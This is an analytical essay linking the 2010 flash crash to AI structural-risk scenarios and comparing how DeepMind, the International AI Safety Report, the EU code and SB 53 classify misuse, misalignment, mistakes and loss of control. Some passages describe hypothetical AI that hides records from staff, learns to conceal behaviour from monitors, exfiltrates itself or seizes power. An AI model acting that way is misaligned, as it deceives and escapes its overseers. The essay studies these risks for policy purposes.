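Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of their findings, reports that investors were already nervous about European government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Much of the trouble centred on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Standing offers to buy it had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

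At 2:32 a fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program tried to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but over five hours and partly by hand.

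High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, bought some of the contracts. Together, these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand. After building up about 3,300, they sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell about 3%.

The fund's program then sold faster because it set its speed by trading volume, which is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the program tries to sell 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared.

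In 14 seconds at 2:45, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared it to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's total.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

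Ordinary shares had a separate crisis. The sudden fall had triggered automatic shutdowns at many trading firms, whose staff had to decide whether to keep trading. Some wondered if the prices on their screens were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. So many firms stopped trading that some orders went through at absurd prices, which dealers had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, report that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and returned to $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

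At its lowest point, the broad market was 9% to 10% below its opening level. The authorities said the crash erased $1 trillion in market value, while Aldrich and colleagues put the loss at hundreds of billions. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-mini trades on May 6 with those of the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A firm that had tested its trading program on ordinary days would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

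Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence for an additional cause. Some traders profit by buying in one market and selling in another, which keeps prices in line. If they stopped, the fund would have had to rely on buyers in a single market.

### One man's false orders

The crash gained a villain five years later, when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao on April 21, 2015. Sarao traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six huge sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly anyone could accept them. To other traders, the orders seemed to come from many sellers.

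Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that his false orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers on the day of the crash. The orders made up as much as 29% of all offers to sell the E-mini.

Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash. They examined the full list of E-mini orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that large orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some firms' programs had reacted to such orders and stopped buying. But they argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

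The timing also suggests that Sarao played a limited role. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. He might have scared off buyers earlier in the afternoon, but the CFTC alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days, and only one had a crash like this. His deception can't have been enough by itself. A large sale wasn't enough either, since the fund's earlier one had caused no crash. The regulators' explanation, a hasty sale in a nervous market, still fits the evidence best, with Sarao as at most one more contributor.

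The two sellers were treated very differently. The regulators called the fund's sale the main trigger but did not name the company in their report. Sarao initially faced up to 380 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), the judge said the case had at first seemed to involve a criminal mastermind. She sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors catch others. The difference in treatment has a good legal basis, because spoofing is a crime and selling too fast usually isn't. But it makes the size of the punishment a poor guide to who did most of the damage.

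Regulators could make their main repair without settling what caused the crash. From June 2010, exchanges halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. A halt gives people time to think, whether a careless program or a deceitful trader caused the move. Prosecuting spoofers does nothing about careless programs. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, because both are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expected systems with those two properties to have "normal accidents", even when nobody intends harm.

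### Getting what can be measured

In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could lose control without any AI system attacking them. He begins by observing that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A company can try many advertisements and see which one sells the most, but it can't use the same method to find out which product will still make its customers glad in 20 years. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

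Suppose a town has 100 burglaries a year and victims report 80 of them. One policy prevents ten burglaries, which cuts reports to 72. Another makes the reporting form so tedious that only half the victims fill it in, which cuts reports to 50. A system that searches for the lowest number of reports will choose the tedious form. The system needs no intent to deceive to do this, and the officials who bought it may sincerely want less crime.

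At first people notice such failures and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complicated, people need AI to find and repair the problems too, and they judge those repairs by other easily measured results. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and laws increasingly only seem to solve problems. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while. Countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily.

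In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people couldn't simply undo the change later because, once a society has delegated most of its work to billions of AI workers, nearly everyone "doing anything in the world", mostly machines, would oppose undoing it. The second half of his essay covers a more sudden danger from AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is much closer to a conflict with an adversary.

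### The production web

Christiano's scenario depends mainly on bad measures. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives competition the central role. His story starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, and companies that refuse to use it lose business to those that do.

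The most automated companies, in industries such as mining and construction, then trade more and more with each other. They replace their remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no paper trail to audit. Critch calls this network of companies the production web.

The companies supply people with plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed consumers. Even their directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they can't shut the companies down because they depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and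 oxygen.

Critch tells the story three times. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the strict countries have to give way. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

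### Many small harms and one shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer taking over, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes many lesser harms over a long period, including misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability. These harms combine and gradually make society less able to cope, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

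A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a country has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a shock it couldn't survive, and each lesser harm doubles that chance by weakening its institutions. After seven such harms, none of them a catastrophe, the chance is about 13% a year. The doubling is a made-up assumption, and the whole argument depends on it. If the harms don't weaken the same institutions, or if people learn from each one, the danger may hardly grow at all.

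Unlike the production web, this scenario includes plenty of ordinary villains. Kasirzadeh's list of harms includes malicious uses of AI, and a hacker or propagandist intends at least part of the damage, but nobody intends the collapse.

### When nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have the money.

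If AI does the work more cheaply, employers stop paying workers to do it. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to those that don't. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have, which gives employers even more reason to use machines. A strike is useless if the factory can run without the strikers. A government that gets its taxes from AI profits has less need to keep its citizens happy.

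Each change makes the others harder to resist. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Past tyrannies needed people to work and fight for them, which limited how badly they could treat people and for how long. Kulveit and colleagues fear this limit would disappear.

In the milder of two outcomes they describe, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits but have little say in what happens. In the more severe one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI dangers by their causes, treats this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and not defined by any single agent or event. It suggests that much of the protection would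 have to come late in the process, for example by making sure that people without jobs can still meet their needs.

| Scenario | Do the AI systems need the wrong goals? | Main obstacle to turning back | Does it end suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first scenario | Yes, goals that are easy to measure | Repairs rely on the same kind of system | No |
| Production web | Yes, producing more at people's expense | People depend on the companies | No |
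| Accumulative risk | Not necessarily | Institutions are too weak to recover | Yes, after a shock |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | People have lost their bargaining power | Not necessarily |

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so better methods of aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

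### Would changing one actor help?

Like the 1965 blackout, the flash crash probably doesn't count as structural risk, because a change by one actor could have prevented it. But such a change can prevent one disaster without making the next much less likely. If the fund had spread its sale over five hours again, the market would very likely have got through that afternoon, but it would still have been fragile, and another hasty sale might have brought it down a month later.

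The claim that changing one actor would not help is most convincing for an ordinary company in the production web. Suppose ten companies share a market equally, and automation makes each of them 10% cheaper to run. If one refuses to automate, the other nine can undercut it and take its customers, so the whole market ends up automated anyway. A law binding all ten would work, so the claim is false whenever a single government, which is also an actor, can regulate the whole market. In Critch's third version, the companies escape regulation by moving to countries with looser rules. The claim then becomes one about international competition, where treaties might help.

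The three versions of Critch's story illustrate his claim but can't test it, since he wrote all the endings. He cites other researchers' work on races in which companies lower their safety standards to keep up, but he also notes that some industries have raced towards higher standards. Whether competition leads to disaster therefore depends on the industry and its rules.

The claim is wrong in the simple model of accumulative risk, where preventing one of the seven harms cuts the yearly chance of collapse from about 13% to about 6%. That would be an excellent result for one regulator. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore more encouraging than Critch's to someone working on a single problem, such as misinformation.

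The claim is also weaker if only a few actors matter. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, notes that seven technology giants and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research. One firm's refusal makes no difference in a market of thousands of small firms, but when a few companies build the systems that everyone else uses, one of them can at least delay a dangerous product and may persuade a government to restrain the others.

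### Agents of doom

That concentration is also the basis of a moral objection. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) considers who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe and discusses the researcher Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom". Torres's earlier work had looked for people who might want to destroy the world, while Kemp's phrase refers to those who would do most to cause a catastrophe, whether or not they wanted one.

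On this view, blaming "competitive pressure" is convenient because nobody can be sued, voted out or sent to prison for it. But the pressure consists of decisions made by identifiable people on particular boards and in particular ministries. Researchers have been publishing these scenarios for years, so those people can't claim that nobody warned them. By Kulveit and colleagues' own account, companies also use their wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them. If a company lobbies against a safety rule and then says competition forced it to be unsafe, it helped create the pressure it is blaming.

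The experiments on discriminatory algorithms give this objection some support. If people blame a company less when its software is at fault, they may blame it even less when there seems to be no culprit, although those experiments didn't test that.

Critch answers that two descriptions of the same disaster are compatible: that competition gradually excluded people from control, and that many companies and governments destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part although none was the main cause. He compares these to a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the human body. The first description is a reason to reduce competition, and the second is a reason to change what the companies and their AI systems aim for. He thinks both changes are probably necessary.

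An actor can be responsible for a harm it didn't intend and couldn't have prevented alone. Suppose ten factories each release one unit of poison into a river, and five units are enough to kill the fish. If any one factory had stopped, the other nine units would still have killed them. Each factory is still to blame, because it contributed to a harm it should have foreseen.

The flash crash and the AI scenarios differ in how foreseeable the harm is. Aldrich and colleagues thought that Sarao could not have foreseen a crash, and the fund might say the same. An AI company that has read Critch's essay has a weaker case for saying so, although reading a published scenario is very different from knowing that it will happen.

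A company still shares responsibility when it says that stopping alone would bankrupt it. That risk may excuse it for carrying on, but not for opposing a rule that would make its rivals stop too. This seems to me the right way to reconcile the two views.

### Would people notice and change course?

All four scenarios take years, which gives people time to object. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team give this far too little weight. They describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as profits buying political influence that brings more profits, but leave too little room for feedback that counters it, such as protests, strikes and new political movements. Their societies therefore slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be historically unusual. Jedlička also criticises a 2025 model by Ishizaki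 and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself without interruption, for assuming "no external disruptions".

Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. On this view, forecasts that extend current trends in a straight line are likely to be wrong, because people react to the trends and even to the forecasts.

This is a good criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less persuasive as reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice, and answer that noticing may not be enough if companies already have more influence over governments than voters do. Christiano expects populist movements for reform but thinks they will mostly be badly aimed. In Critch's third version, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find they can't do it without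 a civil war.

Jedlička doesn't expect opposition to go smoothly either. The paper's main proposal is that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. One of its examples is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail.

The flash crash suggests that people also need safeguards set up in advance and the means to correct mistakes. Traders noticed within minutes that something was wrong, but many withdrew, which made prices fall further. The automatic pause helped because the exchange had set it up beforehand. It also helped that some people still had money and a rough idea of what a share in Accenture was worth. In gradual disempowerment, the people who would have to correct the mistake are losing their money and influence, so a correction has to come early.

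People need a warning sign to correct a problem early, and a 10% fall in five minutes is much easier to detect than a slow loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Workers' share of income is an obvious candidate, because it has been so stable that a steady fall would stand out. But it would miss a loss of political influence, and governments could be slow to respond to a fall in it while benefits and dividends kept most people comfortable.

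## How AI developers and governments sort threats by intent

An AI company has to prepare for hackers, misaligned models, ordinary faults and slow changes such as gradual disempowerment, and no single defence works against all of them. Developers and governments therefore sort the dangers into groups, often by who, if anyone, wanted the harm. The sorting influences which dangers a company works on and which ones it must assess by law.

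### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to stop advanced AI from seriously harming humanity. It covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by which defences would work, so it sorts them by who has bad intentions rather than by whether the harm involves, say, computers or germs.

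| Area | What happens | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not want | The AI |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | None |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | None |

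Some events belong to more than one area. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help copy it off the company's computers, and the company would then need defences against both the AI and the criminal.

Other events fit none of these categories. If a developer used its own AI to seize power, nobody would have acted against the developer's wishes, so the seizure would be neither misuse nor misalignment. Shah and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, but the gap is surprising in a list based on who has bad intentions.

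### What an AI "knows"

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use much more broadly than most people would. An AI "knows" the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason from information in the model or its training. The reason counts as known if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the AI can't put it into words.

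They call this an intrinsic reason. An extrinsic reason lies outside the AI. For example, if a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the harm is a mistake.

Under this definition, a program that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned, even if it has no plan and doesn't resist correction. It is an adversary only in a very loose sense, and most participants in Bigman's experiments on hiring would probably have seen no bad intent in it. DeepMind's researchers define intent differently for a practical reason. A developer can find the loan program's bias by examining the program, but couldn't learn about the funeral by examining the chatbot.

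Whether an AI believes its actions are legitimate doesn't change the category either. For example, a company might train an AI to trade shares, rewarding it for profits and penalising it whenever it is caught using inside information. This training may favour an AI that believes its illegal trades are legitimate. Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment because the harm stems from the training.

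They worry most about an AI that pursues a long-term goal, knows that people don't want it to, and deliberately takes power from them. Such an AI would be an adversary in the full sense. They thought it very likely that AI would become good enough at planning to do this. They were much less sure that training would give it such a goal, rating that anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

### One burnt-out power line, four causes

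Their example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power cut. The same line could also burn out for reasons that fall under each of the other areas.

In a case of misuse, a hacker gets into the control room and tells the AI to overload the line. In a case of misalignment, the AI has read the maintenance record but overloads the line anyway, because its training rewarded cheap electricity, and it leaves the record out of its report to the staff. A structural risk could arise if several companies had AI systems sharing the grid, and each sent as much power as it could down the cheapest line. If one company held back, the others would use the spare capacity, so the line would burn out anyway.

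| Area | Who knew or wanted what | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The AI did not know the line was weak | Give it the maintenance records, and try it on a small part of the grid first |
| Misuse | The hacker wanted a power cut | Restrict who can give commands, and train the AI to refuse harmful ones |
| Misalignment | The AI knew, and the developer did not want the harm | Improve its training, limit its permissions and monitor what it does |
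| Structural risk | Each company wanted to save money, and none wanted a power cut | Set a limit on the line that binds every company |

The defences against misuse and misalignment allow for an opponent who adapts. Shah and colleagues want testers to try to misuse the company's own models, with extra advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. Against misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. They also warn against training an AI on its monitor's warnings, since the AI, unlike a simple component such as a relay, might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

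A shield, a system that checks each action before it takes effect, could help in all four cases. A fixed limit on the power in the line would have protected the line no matter who wanted the overload, provided neither the hacker nor the AI could change the limit. But shields can also cause accidents. The relay that started the 1965 blackout was this kind of check, and its limit had become too low.

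Small details can move an event from one area to another. If the AI never opened the database that contained the maintenance record, the burnt-out line looks like a mistake. If its training had taught it to skip such checks because they take time, the case is misalignment, because the cause was inside the AI. An investigator might need to examine the model itself to tell which.

### Are mistakes already under control?

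DeepMind's paper covers defences against misuse and misalignment and leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. The argument for leaving out mistakes is more debatable. Shah and colleagues think testing and other standard safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and that these methods have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They also argue that defences strong enough for an adversary should be enough for a mistake.

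The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to that last argument, because the bug was in a program meant to stop attackers. Testing can also fail, as it did when the defect behind the Microsoft 365 email outage of November 12, 2026 got through both Microsoft's tests and a gradual release. Neither outage came close to the severe harm that concerns Shah and colleagues, so their conclusion could still be right.

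The comparison with human mistakes is also weak because many copies of an AI can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 control rooms each have a 1% chance of a certain error on a hot day, so the average is one error. If different people run the rooms and err independently, the chance of ten or more errors that day is less than one in a million. If copies of the same AI run them all and share a blind spot, there is a 1% chance that all 100 make the error together.

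Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. The first is that an AI doing original research might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. They suggest that mirror life could have been an example if scientists had not already published a warning about it. This is quite believable, since human scientists worked towards mirror life for years before they recognised the risk. The second exception is military AI, because competition could push countries to use it in extremely dangerous settings before it is ready.

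Their first remedy for mistakes is to make AI more capable, so that it has fewer gaps in its knowledge and skills. That would probably work, but a more capable AI is also more useful to a hacker and more dangerous if it is misaligned. The other remedies, which don't have this drawback, are to keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, to use shields, and to introduce each system in stages, as companies have done with self-driving cars.

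DeepMind's priorities seem to conflict with the prediction by Hägele and colleagues that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents. Both could be right if accidents are more common but adversaries cause most of the worst damage. DeepMind's broad definition of knowing also reduces the disagreement. An AI that gets distracted while running a nuclear plant fails for a reason inside the model, so Shah and colleagues might call it misaligned and within their scope. But they define a mistake as the result of a short sequence of outputs and a structural risk as involving several actors, so a long series of unrelated blunders by one AI doesn't fit either definition well.

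### Loss of control as a malfunction

An international team of more than 100 experts sorted the risks differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence on advanced AI for governments, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They divided the risks into three groups:

- malicious use, which covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
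- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. DeepMind puts most such cases under misalignment and treats the AI as an adversary, while the report lists them alongside flawed code and made-up facts. The report's grouping makes sense for sorting harms by what the developer wanted, because the developer wanted none of them. It makes less sense as a guide to defences, because an AI might behave better when somebody is checking it, and flawed code doesn't. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed.

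They judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems weren't yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. They were more worried about reliability than Shah and colleagues had been. They wrote that existing techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. They also found that pre-release tests don't reliably predict a system's real-world risk. If so, testing is a weaker safeguard against mistakes than DeepMind's paper suggests, at least until the tests improve.

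### Rules in Europe and California

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, the makers of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that sign can expect enforcement to focus on whether they follow the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for enforcement.

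Every company that signs the chapter must assess four "systemic" risks, which in EU law means risks of large-scale harm. Three are mainly about people with bad intentions: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition doesn't depend on the model's goals, so a company can't rule out a loss of control by arguing that its model had no harmful aim.

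For each of the four risks, the company must set measurable levels based on what its models can do, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also protect its models from theft, and the code describes the potential attackers in detail. One kind is equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on the operation.

The code is much vaguer about accidents. The first of the four risks includes accidents with dangerous materials. Otherwise, the code lists "major accidents" only as one example of what a company should consider when it looks for further risks. The company has to deal with them only if it decides that they meet the code's definition of a systemic risk. One condition is that the risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, which might exclude a grid failure that a simpler program could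 also cause.

Intent hardly matters after something has gone wrong. The time limit for a first report depends on the harm, and starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

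If the burnt-out power line caused a serious and irreversible disruption, all four versions of the story would have the same two-day deadline. That is sensible, because the company may not know by then which version is true. The code also treats the theft of a model and a model's own escape as the same kind of breach.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on what the AI does than on intent. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the AI doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder,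 assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

An AI that burned out a power line by mistake would probably fall outside the law's definition however many people died, because a human who did the same thing unknowingly would not usually be guilty of murder. The definition draws on criminal law, in which intent matters a great deal, but a machine's intent may be impossible to establish.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Ordinary accidents |
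|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A main focus | A main focus, under misalignment | Out of scope |
| Safety Report | Malicious use | A malfunction | A malfunction |
| EU code | Must assess | Must assess | Mostly left to the company to identify |
| SB 53 | Covers weapons and some cyberattacks | Covers it | Mostly outside the definition of catastrophic risk |

### Before the last step

Years before these schemes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to studying what set off an avalanche without asking how the slope got so steep.

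One example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned those brakes off, so better software might not have saved the victim. The engineers feared that a car that braked too often would look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

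The car crash wouldn't count as a structural risk under DeepMind's definition, since one engineer could have prevented it by insisting that the brakes stay enabled. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in the level of risk, not just a single crash. If that engineer had refused to disable the brakes, the pressure to take short cuts would have remained, and another short cut might have appeared elsewhere in the car. The same was true of the hasty sale in the flash crash.

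Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe a danger in which no AI fails and nobody misuses one. AI might help a country find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival could then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The two compare this to the railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required countries to mobilise quickly and completely. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war. Structural causes like this are generally harder to prove than a specific act, such as someone turning off a brake.

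Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper that leaves structural risks out of scope. The two positions are compatible because the solutions in the 2019 article depend on regulators, shared norms and treaties rather than a company's engineers. But an AI company is part of the competition that creates the pressure, and it can reduce its own contribution.

### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that most of the risk to humanity's survival from AI comes from people who see a danger and accept it for their own benefit. Such recklessness fits neither category. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers, while calling it misuse implies that someone wanted to destroy the world, which almost nobody does.

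Several researchers defended "accident" in the comments. John Wentworth said the word made him think of industrial accidents, where the risk is often painfully obvious and nobody has dealt with it. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the US president's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, thought "structural" implied less blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a problem structural suggests that no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when competition was pushing them to be less careful.

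The experiments on blame partly support both sides. The label "accident" may well help a careless company, but not one that people think should have foreseen the harm. One commenter suggested using "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning wasn't about them.

Krueger's argument is more persuasive as a criticism of the categories than of the word. DeepMind's four areas depend on what the user wanted and what the AI knew, but not on what the developer knew. If a company's grid AI burns out the power line, that counts as a mistake whether the company skipped the safety tests to launch before a rival or tested the AI for a year and was unlucky. An engineer might repair both systems in the same way, but a court or a regulator should treat the two companies very differently.

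### Sorting in order to choose a defence

DeepMind's researchers can fairly answer that they sorted the risks to help engineers choose defences, not to assign blame. That choice depends heavily on whether an opponent will look for a way round the defences. Engineers can handle mixed cases by combining defences.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes recklessness without giving it a category of its own. It divides the causes of harm into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats accidents, competition and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers" that make all three worse. This works well for recklessness, because a company that cuts corners may fail to lock out hackers, fail to notice that its model is misaligned, or both. Accidents fit less well, because they can cause harm without amplifying anything else. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 1,600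 documented AI risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into any single category.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats intent as one of seven properties of a risk. Others include whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing, and whether one actor is involved or many. The paper lists defences for each property. Those for intentional harm include checking who customers are and disrupting malicious use, while those for unintentional harm include finding out why systems failed and holding people accountable for harm that nobody intended.

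The term "threat modelling" can leave out accidents. The EU code's drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, and the paper on the seven properties adds that "threat modelling" implies someone is making the threat. A team that begins by listing its enemies could easily overlook an accidental cause, such as a bad setting on a relay.

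The argument that categories only guide engineers is convincing when engineers use them to choose between defences, but less so when a company or government uses them to decide which dangers to leave to others.

### Public fears and official priorities

People who explain AI risk to the public disagree about what their listeners imagine. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Byrnes wrote that people tend to assume a disaster would be deliberate, even when he repeatedly tells them he means one nobody wanted. Krueger thought they were more likely to picture a science-fiction AI that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, or to dismiss the problem as a boring technical fault. These are only impressions, though they fit Wiener's view that people find it hard to fear something that isn't an enemy. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are partly evidence against that view, since bias was among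 the harms that worried people more than catastrophe did, and bias in a program is usually unintended.

Official priorities also tend to emphasise adversaries. Bengio and colleagues devote about half of their chapter on risks to malicious use and only about a tenth to ordinary reliability problems. The EU code and SB 53 similarly cover weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI more fully than well-meant systems that fail.

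Officials may focus on attacks for reasons other than the public's supposed tendency to fear villains more than accidents. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, and defences need constant attention because attackers adapt. Existing safety rules for aircraft, medicines and power grids also cover many accidents, whether or not AI caused them. But those rules mostly date from before AI systems could run such things by themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found that AI is still too unreliable for many high-stakes uses. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for plans for accidents that are as detailed as those for attacks.
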